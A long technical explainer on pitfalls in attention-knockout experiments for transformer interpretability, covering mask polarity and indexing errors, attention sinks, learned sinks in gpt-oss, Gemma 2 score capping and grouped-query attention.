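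Without a mask, the output is 1.75. The correct cut lowers it by 0.11 and eager attention lowers it by 0.06, so the failed cut looks like a real effect about half as large. The weight on key 2 falls from 0.30 to 0.14, so a check that only tests whether the weight fell would pass. SDPA handles the row as eager attention does if the row's entries are floats. If they are integers, SDPA raises an error, which is the best outcome for the experimenter.

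A PyTorch forum post, *Use attn_mask to enforce causality in MultiheadAttention?*, includes the attention weights from a whole mask of this kind. The input was eight identical tokens and the mask was a floating-point lower triangle of ones. The first token's attention should all have been on itself. Instead, the weight was 0.28 on itself and 0.10 on each of the seven future tokens, so 72% of its attention went to tokens the mask should have blocked.

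The last row in that output was correct, with 0.125 on each token, because its mask entries were all ones and adding 1 to every score doesn't change the softmax. Many knockout experiments measure only the last position, where this test would have shown no error.

### Reversed polarity

PyTorch's SDPA and `MultiheadAttention` use opposite conventions for boolean masks. True lets a position take part in attention in SDPA but blocks it in `MultiheadAttention`. Each function accepts a mask written for the other without raising an error, because the type and shape are right.

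A reversed knockout mask keeps only the edges that the experimenter wanted to cut. If the experimenter meant to cut a few edges, the reversed mask cuts nearly all the others, and the output usually changes a lot. The experimenter can mistake this change for strong evidence that the chosen edges matter.

Reversing the causal mask makes each position attend only to later tokens, and the last position has none. The post *nn.MultiheadAttention with triangular mask* shows a six-token mask with ones on and below the diagonal, although True blocks attention, according to the documentation. Its last row is all ones, which blocks every key. An ordinary softmax turns that row into NaN, which reveals the mistake. Current SDPA would return zeros, and the model would still make a prediction at its last position, which had attended to no tokens.

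Converting between data types can also reverse a mask. The float row 0, −∞, 0, 0 blocks key 2, but converting it to booleans turns zeros into False and −∞ into True. SDPA keeps the keys marked True, so it keeps key 2 and blocks the rest. The transformers library had this bug in its code for Llama 4, a language model from Meta. According to transformers' *In Llama4 fix wrongly inverted causal attention mask when using SDPA implementation*, the code received a float mask with the data type's minimum value in its blocked cells and converted it to booleans. The developer who fixed it suspected that nobody had tested the SDPA version thoroughly.

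A hook that handles both float and boolean masks can easily be correct for only one of them. If it blocks an edge by writing the data type's minimum into a float mask and True into a boolean mask, the float version works. The boolean version writes True into a cell that was already True, so the output is identical to the normal run.

TorchLean's catalogue includes an example of reversed causal masking, and the corrected code comes with a test that every weight on a future token is exactly 0. Running the same test on knocked-out edges would catch reversed masks, 1/0 masks and NaNs. It would miss a fully masked row whose weights the code had replaced with zeros, so the test should also check that the remaining weights in each row sum to the expected total.

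### Swapped axes

In PyTorch and TransformerLens, the last two axes of the mask are the query position and the key position, in that order. Code that swaps them, such as a direct copy of Brinkmann and colleagues' formula, blocks an edge the causal mask has already closed and leaves the intended edge open. The swap raises no error because the mask for a single pass over a text is square.

Swapping the query and key axes still cuts some of the intended edges when the two groups of tokens overlap. Suppose positions 5–8 should not read positions 3–6. The causal mask leaves 15 of these edges open, and the swapped code cuts only three: position 5 to itself, position 6 to itself, and position 6 to position 5. The resulting small drop could look like a weak finding.

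In a model without a causal mask, swapping an edge's two positions still cuts a real edge, the one in the opposite direction. Wu and colleagues also trained models whose image patches could attend to each other in both directions. Swapping two patches' positions in such a model's mask would give a valid measurement of the opposite edge instead of the intended one.

PyTorch's indexing can also leave edges open even when the axes are in the right order. If code gives a list of three query positions and a list of three key positions, PyTorch pairs them up and changes only three cells instead of all nine combinations. It raises an error for three queries and two keys because it can't pair them up, but it gives no warning when the lists are the same length.

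### Shifted positions

Experimenters often find word positions by splitting the text into tokens separately from the model run. If the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) then adds a start token, every token moves one place later. A subject at positions 1–3 moves to 2–4, so a mask on positions 1–3 blocks the start token and leaves the last subject token readable. The experimenter may still see a clear drop in the probability of the answer and credit it to the subject, since Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first token lowers that probability by itself.

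Left padding shifts each text by an amount that depends on its length. If a ten-token text is in a batch whose longest text has 14 tokens, four padding tokens go in front of it, and a subject at positions 2–4 moves to 6–8. A mask on positions 2–4 then covers only padding, which is already masked, so it cuts nothing new. The longest text has no padding, so its cut is correct. The batch average therefore mixes real knockouts with failed ones and gives a smaller but plausible effect. TransformerLens corrects the position information in queries and keys for padding, but its score tensors still include the padding positions, so a hook has to add the offset to its indices.

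Counting from the end solves this only if the padding comes before the text. If the padding comes after, the last index points to a padding token, and a knockout there leaves the last real token untouched.

Images can cause much larger shifts. Wu and colleagues' models represent an image with 576 patch tokens. If the experimenter's version of the text has a single placeholder for the image, the index of every later token is off by 575. PyTorch raises an error if a single index is beyond the end of the mask. But a slice that lies entirely beyond the end selects no cells, so assigning minus infinity to it changes nothing and raises no error.

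*VLA-Trace* groups structural tokens, such as the start token and line breaks, separately from the words of the instruction. Its results show that exactly which tokens are hidden can matter a lot. In the robot-control model OpenVLA, hiding a line-break token during action generation lowered the success rate by 0.4 percentage points, while hiding the prompt lowered it by 70.5.

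## What does a cut do when attention rests on a sink?

If a head gives most of its attention to a sink, cutting any other key moves nearly all of that key's weight to the sink and changes little else. Cutting the sink itself spreads its weight over the remaining keys, whose weights can grow tenfold.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink as a token that receives a very large share of attention and carries little content. In most language models the sink is the first token. According to the survey, this token often has the highest weight in 98% of the heads of Llama and other widely used models.

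### Why heads attend to the first token

Softmax weights sum to one, so a head can't give every key a weight of zero, even when none is relevant. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, explains that models instead put the unwanted weight on a fixed position, usually the first, and learn a small value vector there, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In a 350-million-parameter model that Wang trained, value vectors at the first position were on average 0.36 times as long as those at later positions.

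*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) tested this explanation on small one-layer models, using a task in which the model has to act only at a trigger position. With softmax, all positions except the trigger put nearly all their attention weight on the first token. With ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, the model reached comparable accuracy with almost no weight on the first token.

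Losing the sink can be very damaging. MIT HAN Lab found that models produced gibberish in long conversations once the software deleted old tokens to save memory. Always keeping the first four tokens solved the problem. Deleting the first tokens cuts every edge to the sink, so the deletion was in effect an accidental knockout.

How a model forms its sink depends on the architecture. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the process in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2:

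1. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. The MLP in the first layer turns the vector for position 1 into one with a few extremely large coordinates.
2. Each query in GPT-2 includes a learned constant, the query bias, which is the same for every token.
3. In later layers, the key matrices line up those large coordinates with the query bias. This raises the score of position 1 by a large amount, whichever token is reading.

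On 300 short texts, GPT-2's tokens in the second half of the text gave position 1 an average attention weight of 0.563. Removing the query bias lowered this to 0.251, and replacing the first position vector with the second lowered it to 0.017. Erasing the first token's embedding left the weight at 0.561. So in GPT-2, the position creates the sink and the word there hardly matters. Ran-Milo and colleagues stress that other models must use other circuits, since many have sinks but no query bias.

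Where the sink forms also depends on training. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compared models trained with and without a special start token. In models trained without one, the sink formed on whatever token came first, though it was slightly weaker. Models that always had a start token in training lost their sink when the token was left out at inference. Forgetting the start token in such a model therefore removes the sink from both the normal run and the knockout run, so comparing the two won't reveal the mistake.

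### Cutting the target and cutting the sink

Suppose a head puts 0.90 of its weight on the first token (the sink), 0.08 on the target of the experiment and 0.02 elsewhere. Let their values be 0, 1 and 3 respectively, where 0 represents the sink's small value vector.

| Operation | First token | Target | Elsewhere | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Target's score set to minus infinity | 0.978 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.065 |
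| Target's weight zeroed | 0.90 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.060 |
| Sink's score set to minus infinity | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| Sink's weight zeroed | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

When the cut removes the target before the softmax, the sink takes 0.078 of the 0.08 attention weight that this frees, and the other key gains only 0.002. A strong sink therefore makes the choice between masking and zeroing much less important for ordinary keys, because it absorbs most of the weight they would otherwise gain.

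Zeroing the sink's own weight leaves the output unchanged here because the sink's value is 0, but masking its score multiplies the output by ten.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives a formula that explains the difference. If the sink's value is close to zero, the head's output is

$$(1 - A_{\text{sink}}) \times \text{(average of the other values, with their weights rescaled to one)}.$$

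The factor $1 - A_{\text{sink}}$ scales the head's output and equals 0.10 in the example. Masking the sink raises the factor to 1 without removing any content. A knockout that masks the sink in every head of a layer therefore amplifies the heads that were contributing least by the largest factor.

Later layers may absorb some of this amplification, as they may have done in Zheng and colleagues' robot experiment. In that experiment, zeroing the first token's value had the larger effect on the planned actions, which suggests that a sink's value isn't always negligible. *Attention Sinks* (2025) argues that sinks do more than collect attention weight. All tokens that attend to the same sink receive its value, and a later layer can use this shared tag to identify them. The paper proves that a two-layer transformer can compute an average this way. For vision-language models, *BOS Summary* (2026)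 cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that affects the output.

An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by applying each edit to the sink separately. If masking has a large effect and zeroing has almost none, amplification of the other keys is the likely cause. If zeroing also has a large effect, the model was using the sink's value.

### Does "all tokens except the subject" include the first token?

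Many knockout experiments block everything except one group of tokens, and the result can depend on whether the first token is blocked too. Suppose the weights are the same as before, with 0.90 on a start token, 0.08 on the subject and 0.02 on the remaining words. If the cut blocks every token except the subject, including the start token, the subject's weight rises from 0.08 to 1.00. If the start token stays readable, the weights become 0.918 on the start token and 0.082 on the subject, so the head behaves almost as it did before the cut.

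Both cuts fit the description "we blocked all tokens except the subject", but they test different things. Leaving the start token unblocked tests whether the model needs the remaining words. Blocking it as well raises the head's attention weight on the subject to 12.5 times its normal value. This increase may produce the right answer even if the model normally gets it another way, or it may break the model for reasons unrelated to the blocked words.

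The same problem arises when the subject comes first. In "Beats Music is owned by" without a start token, "Beats" is both part of the subject and the sink. Blocking the subject removes information about the company and also amplifies whatever else the last position attends to. The amplification would be about 2.3-fold at the average sink weight of 0.563 that Ran-Milo and colleagues measured in the small GPT-2. This may partly explain why Geva and colleagues saw the answer's probability fall when they blocked the first token, whatever it was.

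The simplest remedy is to treat the first token as its own group, keep it readable in the main experiment, and cut only that token in a control run. Prompts in which the subject comes later avoid the overlap between subject and sink. In GPT-2, position determines the sink, so adding any token to the front of the prompt should move the sink off the subject. The extra token can also change the prediction, so the normal run must include it too.

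Sinks can also occur at positions other than the first token. *BOS Summary* describes sinks on image patches that carry little information, so a knockout of "the image" in a vision-language model may cut several sinks along with the content. Inspecting the attention weights before choosing the cut will reveal them. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) labels a head as a sink head if the first token receives at least 40% of its attention, and the same threshold would work for other positions.

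### Learned sinks in gpt-oss

Some models have a sink built into the softmax. In gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI, each head has a learned number $b$ that competes with the real scores:

$$A_{rc} = \frac{e^{s_{rc}}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_{rk}}}.$$

OpenAI's *gpt oss* describes this as a bias in the softmax denominator that lets a head attend to no token. In code, the bias is an extra entry at the end of the row of scores. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model includes this entry in the softmax, then drops its weight before multiplying by the values, without rescaling the other weights. The weights on real tokens therefore sum to less than one by design.

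Suppose attention puts weights of 0.30 and 0.22 on two real keys and 0.48 on a learned sink. Setting the first key's score to minus infinity divides the other two weights by 0.70, which leaves 0.31 on the second key and 0.69 on the sink. Code that instead zeroes the first weight and rescales the remaining real weights to sum to one gives the second key a weight of 1.0, more than three times the correct value. Rescaling them to the original real total of 0.52 is also wrong, because the second key then gets 0.52 instead of 0.31.

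Code that edits weights after the softmax can still get the right answer by dividing by one minus the blocked weight. In ordinary attention this is the same as dividing by the sum of the remaining weights, but here that sum has to include the sink. If the real weights originally sum to $T$ and the cut removes $B$, the new total should be

$$\frac{T-B}{1-B},$$

or $0.22/0.70 = 0.31$ in the example. A test that expects every row to sum to one would reject the correct cut and accept the wrong one.

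*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that a learned sink has the same effect as multiplying ordinary softmax weights by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on how the real scores compare with $b$. In the example, the ordinary weights are 0.58 and 0.42, and the gate is 0.52. After a correct cut, the one remaining key has an ordinary weight of 1, and the gate falls to 0.31. Rescaling the real weights to sum to 1 sets the gate to 1, so the head contributes more when it should contribute less.

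Learned sinks also change the effect of some mask errors from the previous section. Blocking every real key no longer empties the softmax. All the weight goes to the sink, so the head outputs zero, whether the mask uses −10⁹ or minus infinity. A mask of ones is no longer harmless if the code adds it only to the real scores. In gpt-oss, this raises the weights in the example from 0.30 and 0.22 to 0.43 and 0.32. *Heads of Security* points out that, in general, a constant cancels only if it is also added to the sink's score.

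The extra entry can also cause indexing mistakes. If a hook edits the scores after the model has appended the sink, index −1 refers to the sink, not the last token. Code meant to stop the last token from attending to itself would then mask the sink, and the head could no longer use it to put little weight on every token. Wang's own models store the extra entry at the front, which shifts every real key by one place. How to intervene also depends on the attention implementation, since Hugging Face's *gpt oss* documentation rules out SDPA for the gpt-oss models.

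### How much attention do the learned sinks take?

Wang measured the learned sinks in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models, on eight blocks of 1,024 tokens from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The Hugging Face code returns only the weights on real tokens, so Wang calculated each sink's share as one minus their sum, then averaged over heads and layers. The learned sinks received 48% of the attention in the twelve sliding-window layers, where a position can read only recent tokens, and 34% in the twelve layers with full attention. These shares are for raw text and may differ in the chat format that people normally use with the model.

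With shares this large, rescaling the real weights to sum to one would distort the model even if the experimenter cut nothing. It would nearly double the output of a row with 48% on the sink. A hook that renormalizes every row it touches could therefore produce a sizable "knockout effect" with an empty list of edges, so running it that way is a good test for this problem.

Heads can still attend to the first token when a model has a learned sink. Wang found that 9% to 17% of the attention went to the first position in six of the full-attention layers. The value vectors there were 1.1 to 2.9 times as long as usual, which Wang takes as a sign that the heads read this position for its content. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) also found first-token sinks in the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, but suggests that heads may use the first token to write a constant to the residual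 stream, which they can't do with the learned sink because it has no value vector.

Wang's long value vectors fit either explanation, and in both cases cutting the first token would remove something the model uses. It would also amplify the other keys, but this effect would be mild by comparison, since masking a key with 17% of the weight multiplies the other weights by only 1.2. Individual heads may differ greatly from these layer averages. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learned sink of the same type in another model, and the first token remained the main sink in some heads.

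### Keeping only the first and current tokens

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the sink as part of their method. They switch off attention by letting the current token attend only to itself and the first token. They call this Attention Sink ablation and acknowledge that it is the same operation as knocking out all other tokens, but they use it for a different purpose, to disable a whole attention layer while keeping the model in a "relatively reasonable domain".

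They give several reasons for keeping these two tokens. Heads tend to attend to the first token when they have no other function to perform. Keeping the current token lets the layer continue processing information already at that position. In six models with around 7 billion parameters, between 63.9% (OLMo-2) and 79.5% (Llama-3.1) of the attention from the prompt's last token already went to these two positions. The method also needs no second prompt, unlike path patching, which replaces parts of one run with the corresponding parts of another.

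The study used 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is" and the same sentence without the negation. A model passed this negative prompt if it gave "dog" a higher logit than "frog". All six models got at least 91.8% of the positive prompts right, but only 45.2% to 57.6% of the negative ones.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention in later layers was promoting the wrong answers. They applied the ablation at the last token, from a starting layer to the end of the model, and varied the starting layer. At the best starting layer, accuracy on negative prompts rose in every model, for example from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. The best starting layer was always in the second half of the model. They picked it using the same prompts on which they reported accuracy, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

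A second experiment ablated a short window of layers at a time and held the attention weights in all other layers at their normal values. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell sharply when the window was around layer 14 and rose when it was around layer 17. Ablating much later layers made little difference. The researchers concluded that middle layers carry information about negation and that somewhat later ones counteract it. Path patching also pointed to the middle layers, in both Llama and Mistral.

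For a mostly idle head, the arithmetic is convincing evidence that keeping the two tokens leaves the model closer to its normal operation. If the head places 0.90 of its attention on the first token, 0.02 on the current one and 0.08 elsewhere, the ablation changes the first two weights to 0.978 and 0.022. Leaving only the current token readable would raise its weight from 0.02 to 1, fifty times its normal value. In the full models, accuracy on positive prompts also stayed close to normal when the ablation started at the best layer for negative prompts.

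The case is weaker for the heads that matter most to the experiment. The shares of 63.9% to 79.5% are averages over all heads and layers, and a head that moves information about "not an amphibian" will put much less weight on the two tokens. If it puts 0.05 on each of them and 0.90 on the phrase, the ablation raises each token's weight to 0.50. The head no longer reads the phrase, but it reads the current token at ten times its usual strength. Zhou and colleagues correctly argue that a changed answer can't come from information introduced by another prompt, but it could still come from this amplification.

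Súkeník and colleagues' analysis helps explain why the current token is the less neutral of the two. They prove that, under certain conditions, a head can output zero for a token only by sending all its attention to the first token, provided the first token's value is zero. When a token attends only to itself, it receives nothing from other positions, but the head still writes an update based on that token. Keeping only the first token would therefore switch a head off more completely. It would also remove the normal update from heads that mostly attend to the current token. Heads with at least 40% of their attention on the current token made up 9.5% of heads in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B.

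Zhou and colleagues compared their ablation with LogitLens, which reads a prediction directly from an intermediate layer, and the ablation was more accurate on negative prompts in all six models. But LogitLens skips the later MLPs as well as the later attention layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping the first token. A fairer test would run the same layers three times, keeping the first and current tokens, only the first, or only the current one, and compare the size of the attention output and the model's accuracy on unrelated text.

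## What does score capping change?

Score capping squeezes every attention score into a fixed range. If code blocks an edge before the cap, the cap turns the score of minus infinity into a low but finite number, so the edge keeps a very small attention weight. With Gemma 2's cap, this weight is too small to matter in almost every row. A more likely problem is that the software leaves out the cap, because an experimenter may then compare an uncapped normal run with a capped knockout run.

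### The formula and where it applies

A cap of $c$ replaces each score $s$ with

$$c\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{s}{c}\right).$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the result lies between $-c$ and $c$. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on the open models of that name, gives a cap of 50 for attention scores and 30 for the output logits.

With $c = 50$, small scores barely change. A score of 2 becomes 1.999 and a score of 10 becomes 9.87, so the weights in the four-key example stay the same to two decimals. Large scores shrink much more, with 70 and 60 becoming 44.3 and 41.7. The first key then gets 13 times the weight of the second instead of 22,000 times.

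Gemma 3 dropped the attention cap and normalizes the queries and keys instead. For other models, the configuration usually shows whether there is a cap. The two settings in the Transformers library are `attn_logit_softcapping` and `final_logit_softcapping`. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists 50 and 30 as their defaults for Gemma 2, so a Gemma 2 configuration that omits them still has both caps. Setting either to `None` turns that cap off.

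### Why does the block have to come after the cap?

If the cap comes first, the block works as usual and the key's weight is exactly zero. If the block comes first, the cap changes the blocked score from −∞ to $c\tanh(-\infty) = -c$, which is finite, so the softmax gives the key a nonzero weight. A block of −10⁹ also becomes $-c$.

The blocked key then keeps $e^{-c}$ times the weight of an open key whose score is 0:

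| Cap | Weight relative to a key with score 0 | Number of blocked keys that would match that key |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 30 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 × 10¹³ |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 3,000 |

At a cap of 50, the blocked keys get a negligible share of the attention in a text of any length, unless the open keys have extremely low scores. For example, if an experimenter blocks 1,000 keys and leaves one open, the blocked keys get half the attention only when the open key's score before capping is about −65.

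Blocked tokens receive more attention when the cap is smaller. If the cap is 8 and 10,000 tokens of a long document are blocked, leaving only keys 1, 3 and 4 of the four-key example open, the blocked tokens together still receive 25% of the attention. If only key 2 were blocked, it would receive just 0.003%, so the code would appear to work in a test on a short prompt.

If every key in a row is blocked, all the row's scores become $-c$ at any cap, including 50. Attention is then uniform, as it is with a mask of −10⁹, and there is no NaN to signal the error. If the code also applies the causal mask before the cap, future tokens get an equal share of attention too.

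Adapting older code can easily produce the wrong order. A knockout written for GPT-2 might edit the scores right after the dot product, which is fine because GPT-2 has no cap. If the programmer then adds Gemma 2's cap just before the softmax, the code will cap the scores after blocking them instead of before.

Checking that the blocked weight is exactly zero catches the wrong order in most formats. With a cap of 50, key 2 in the example would keep a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²³, which float32 and bfloat16 can represent. Float16 rounds it to zero, so the check would miss the error.

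The order also matters for an edit that only strengthens or weakens an edge. Adding $\log 2$ to a score after the cap always doubles the key's relative weight. Adding it before a cap of 50 has almost the same effect when the score is near 0, but multiplies the relative weight by only 1.47 when the score is 40.

*CuBridge* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for adapting attention code to new variants, describes the variants as changes to a three-step sequence of computing the scores, masking them and normalizing them. Capping changes the scores, so it belongs in the first step, before masking.

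In eager attention, the Gemma 2 code that Hugging Face (2024) wrote for Transformers scales the scores, caps them, adds the mask and then takes the softmax. Because the code adds the mask after the cap, a knockout written into the mask is complete.

TransformerLens also caps the scores before it applies the causal mask and runs the score hook, so a block set in that hook is complete. The library's coverage report of May 2026 shows that none of the tests ran the line that caps the scores. The order is correct from reading the code, but comparing the library's Gemma 2 output with that of the original model is a sensible check.

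### What happens when the software omits the cap?

In Transformers, Gemma 2's attention layer passes the cap as an argument called `softcap` to whichever attention implementation, or backend, the configuration names. Eager attention applies the cap. The library's SDPA function has no parameter for it, but accepts any extra named arguments and ignores this one, so Python raises no error and the model runs without its attention cap. The final-output cap is unaffected because the model applies it separately.

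Neither the Gemma 2 code nor the SDPA function warns about the missing cap. SDPA prints a warning if the user requests attention weights, but only about being unable to return them. Transformers 4.42.0 advised using eager attention to train Gemma 2, in a message quoted in JaronTHU's forum post *It is strongly recommended to train Gemma2 models with the `eager` attention*. The current Gemma 2 code no longer contains that message.

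The Gemma 2 code doesn't choose a default backend either, so the choice depends on the model's saved configuration, the user's settings and the rest of the library. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 originally loaded with SDPA. In *Default attention to eager implementation*, Hugging Face staff member lysandre blamed "most of the issues with Gemma 2" on SDPA and FlashAttention 2 being on by default, and changed the model's configuration to request eager attention.

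Users can still override that setting by requesting SDPA for speed, and may not realize that this removes the cap. Explicitly requesting eager attention when loading the model keeps the cap, whatever the saved configuration contains.

It is less clear how much the missing cap matters. The first version of *Gemma 2* (June 2024) explains that Google deliberately removed the attention cap from Transformers and from vLLM, a program for serving models, because common versions of FlashAttention couldn't apply it at the time. FlashAttention is a fused kernel, a GPU routine that computes attention in one operation. According to the report, tests with and without the cap found the quality of generated text "minimally impacted" on most evaluations, though some tasks might suffer slightly. The report's published results all used the cap.

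This doesn't necessarily contradict lysandre's diagnosis, because the Google tests compared the model with and without the cap, while lysandre's change switched the whole backend, which can alter more than the cap. Neither result settles what happens in a knockout experiment. Two versions of a model can score equally well on a benchmark and still distribute attention differently in particular heads, and a knockout measures those differences.

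A fused kernel can apply the cap. When llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, added Gemma 2's caps, it turned FlashAttention off for that model. JohannesGaessler's later change, *CPU/CUDA*, built the cap into the kernel and made FlashAttention available for Gemma 2 again.

### An uncapped baseline and a capped knockout

Leaving out the cap in only one run is worse than leaving it out in both, which still gives a valid knockout on a slightly different model. The mismatch can happen if an experimenter collects the normal outputs with SDPA because it is fast, then switches to eager attention for the knockout because the hook needs access to the scores.

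Suppose a head has three keys with scores of 70, 60 and 60 and values of 1, 3 and 5. The experimenter cuts the edge to the third key, and the cap is 50.

| Where the cap applies | Output without the cut | Output with the cut | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs | 1.39 | 1.14 | −0.25 |
| Neither run | 1.0003 | 1.0001 | −0.0002 |
| Knockout run only | 1.00 | 1.14 | +0.14 |

The mixed comparison gives the wrong sign. Cutting the edge lowers the output by 0.25, but switching the cap on raises it by 0.39, so the experimenter sees only the sum, a rise of 0.14. The cap has a large effect here because the scores are high. With the scores of the four-key example, the mixed comparison would be almost right.

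Averaging over many prompts won't necessarily remove the error, since changing the backend may shift the results for every prompt in the same direction. The normal run has to use the same backend as the knockout, preferably with the same hooks and an empty list of edges.

### How does the final-output cap affect the measured result?

Gemma 2's other cap applies to the logits after the last layer. It changes the values by which experimenters usually measure a knockout's effect, but it can't open or close an attention edge.

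The final cap compresses differences between large logits. It multiplies a small change near a raw logit of $x$ by $1 - \tanh^2(x/30)$, which is 1 at $x = 0$ but only 0.22 at $x = 42$. Logits of that size are normal in Gemma 2. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measured the raw logits of the two competing answers in a range of tasks and found a median of 42, which is 1.4 times the cap of 30.

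Suppose a knockout lowers the right answer's raw logit by 2 and leaves the wrong answer's unchanged. On a prompt where the two logits start at 42 and 39, the capped difference between them falls from 0.71 to 0.25, a drop of 0.46. On a second prompt, where they start at 12 and 9, it falls from 2.66 to 0.91, a drop of 1.75. The same change in raw logits looks almost four times as large on the second prompt.

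Capping preserves the order of the logits, so it doesn't affect which answer ranks first or any accuracy based on that ranking. Probabilities computed from the capped logits are correct because they are the ones the model uses. But capping does change the size of logit differences, so a smaller drop in Gemma 2 than in Llama doesn't by itself show that Gemma 2 relies less on the edge.

Tanyel and Ayvaz used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another prompt, rather than cutting attention edges. They measured the change in the difference between two logits. Knockout studies often use the same measure, so Tanyel and Ayvaz's results on the cap are still relevant.

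With the final cap on, a gradient-based estimate of the effect of changing Gemma 2's whole input was off by a median of about 6%. With the cap removed and the weights, prompts and internal states kept the same, the error was about 3%. That is in line with the 2.5% to 3.9% for the other three large models tested, which have no such cap.

They compared five measures of how well gradients describe the change in output. Removing the cap brought three measures into the range of the other models and closed 74.5% and 99.6% of the gap on the remaining two. The cap therefore explains most, but not all, of Gemma 2's difference from the other models. Gradient-based estimates of knockout effects, such as the one in *WISH*, would probably also be less accurate on capped logits.

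Rounding can hide small effects. In bfloat16, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. A raw logit of 42 becomes 26.6 after capping, where a step of 0.125 corresponds to a raw change of about 0.6. A knockout with a smaller effect may therefore leave the recorded logit unchanged. Hugging Face's code keeps the logits in the model's number format unless it is computing a training loss. Converting them to float32 afterwards can't restore the lost detail.

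Turning off `final_logit_softcapping` gives the raw logits without changing anything inside the model. An experimenter can then report raw logit differences alongside the model's real probabilities. Anyone reading predictions directly from the residual stream, as LogitLens does, should check whether the code applies the final cap. If it doesn't, comparing those logits with the model's normal output mixes capped and uncapped numbers.

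### Which failed replications can capping explain?

When two groups get different results from the same Gemma 2 model and one of them used SDPA, missing attention capping is a plausible explanation. Repeating both runs in eager attention, with the cap on and then off, would test this. The final cap is a good explanation when Gemma 2 shows unusually small logit effects, or when gradient estimates work worse there than in other models. Capping can't explain a disagreement between two studies of Llama, Qwen2.5 or Pythia, because those models have no caps.

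If an edge in Gemma 2 still seems to carry information after a knockout, the cause is more likely to be a mask in the wrong cells or another route through the model than a mask applied before the attention cap. Masking before the cap leaves only about 10⁻²² of the weight, unless the knockout left no unmasked cells in the row.

*Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of compressing text into learned input vectors, found that Gemma 3 gained less information from the compressed text than Llama and Pythia did. It suggests that capped output logits might make it harder to separate the correct token from close alternatives, but this explanation remains a guess because the study did not test capping separately from other differences between the models.

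There is reason to doubt that explanation, because a cap of 30 still allows very confident predictions. If the right token has a logit of 25 and 256,000 others have a logit of 0, its probability is above 0.99999. The explanation also requires the tested Gemma 3 models to have a final-output cap, and their configuration files would show whether they do. If they do, rerunning the experiment with the cap turned off would be a much better test than comparing Gemma 3 with other model families.

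## Which edges does a cut reach with shared heads, sliding windows and cached generation?

A cut can remove only edges that exist in the layer and generation step where the code applies it. It affects several heads at once if they share keys, values or a mask. Grouped-query attention, sliding windows and caching also change what an index in a tensor refers to. Code that works on a short prompt in GPT-2 may therefore cut too many edges, the wrong edges or no edges in a newer model.

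### Shared keys and values

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Take a layer with 8 query heads and 2 key-value heads, numbered from 0 as in code. Query heads 0–3 read the keys and values of key-value head 0, and query heads 4–7 read those of key-value head 1. (A comment in TransformerLens's source code has this the wrong way round, with fewer query and key heads than value heads.)

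Each query head still has its own queries, and so its own scores and weights. An experimenter can cut one edge in query head 3 alone by editing that head's score or weight for the edge. Changing the key or value at position $c$ in key-value head 0 affects all four query heads that share it, at every query position that can read $c$.

| Edit | Query heads it reaches | Query positions it reaches |
|---|---|---|
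| Score or weight of query head 3 | 3 | The chosen one |
| Key or value in key-value head 0 | 0–3 | All that can read $c$ |
| Entry in a mask shared by all heads | 0–7 | The chosen one |

An edit that affects every head in the group can hide an effect as well as exaggerate it. Suppose removing a value lowers the answer's logit by 0.8 through head 3 and by 0.5 through head 0, but raises it by 0.9 through head 1. The shared edit then lowers the logit by only about 0.4.

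To find the right key-value head, the experimenter has to know how the model matches query heads to key-value heads. Models usually match them in blocks, so query head $h$ uses key-value head $\lfloor h/4 \rfloor$, which gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 for the eight query heads. Someone might instead assume that the key-value heads alternate and use $h \bmod 2$, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The two orders are easy to confuse in PyTorch, because `repeat_interleave` produces the blocks and `repeat` produces the alternating copies.

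The two orders agree for heads 0, 2, 5 and 7, so a quick test on head 0 would pass. For head 3, the alternating order gives key-value head 1, and an edit there changes heads 4–7 but not head 3. With the same mistake, an experimenter who wants to cut the scores of every head that uses key-value head 0 would pick heads 0, 2, 4 and 6, but only heads 0 and 2 use it.

Forgetting about the sharing causes a similar error. If code uses a query head's number to index a tensor with two key-value heads, query head 1 selects key-value head 1, which serves query heads 4–7. Indices 2 to 7 raise an error, but the slice `4:8` silently selects nothing. Some implementations copy the keys and values into eight heads before computing attention, and editing one copy then affects only one query head. Printing the tensor's shape inside the hook shows whether it has two heads or eight.

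### A mask shared by all heads

The four-dimensional masks that Hugging Face describes have size 1 in the head dimension, and PyTorch applies that single mask to every head. Writing minus infinity at head index 0 therefore cuts the edge in all eight query heads. Cutting edges in only some heads, as Floro and Benedetto did in two or three heads per model, requires a mask with a full head dimension or an edit to the attention scores.

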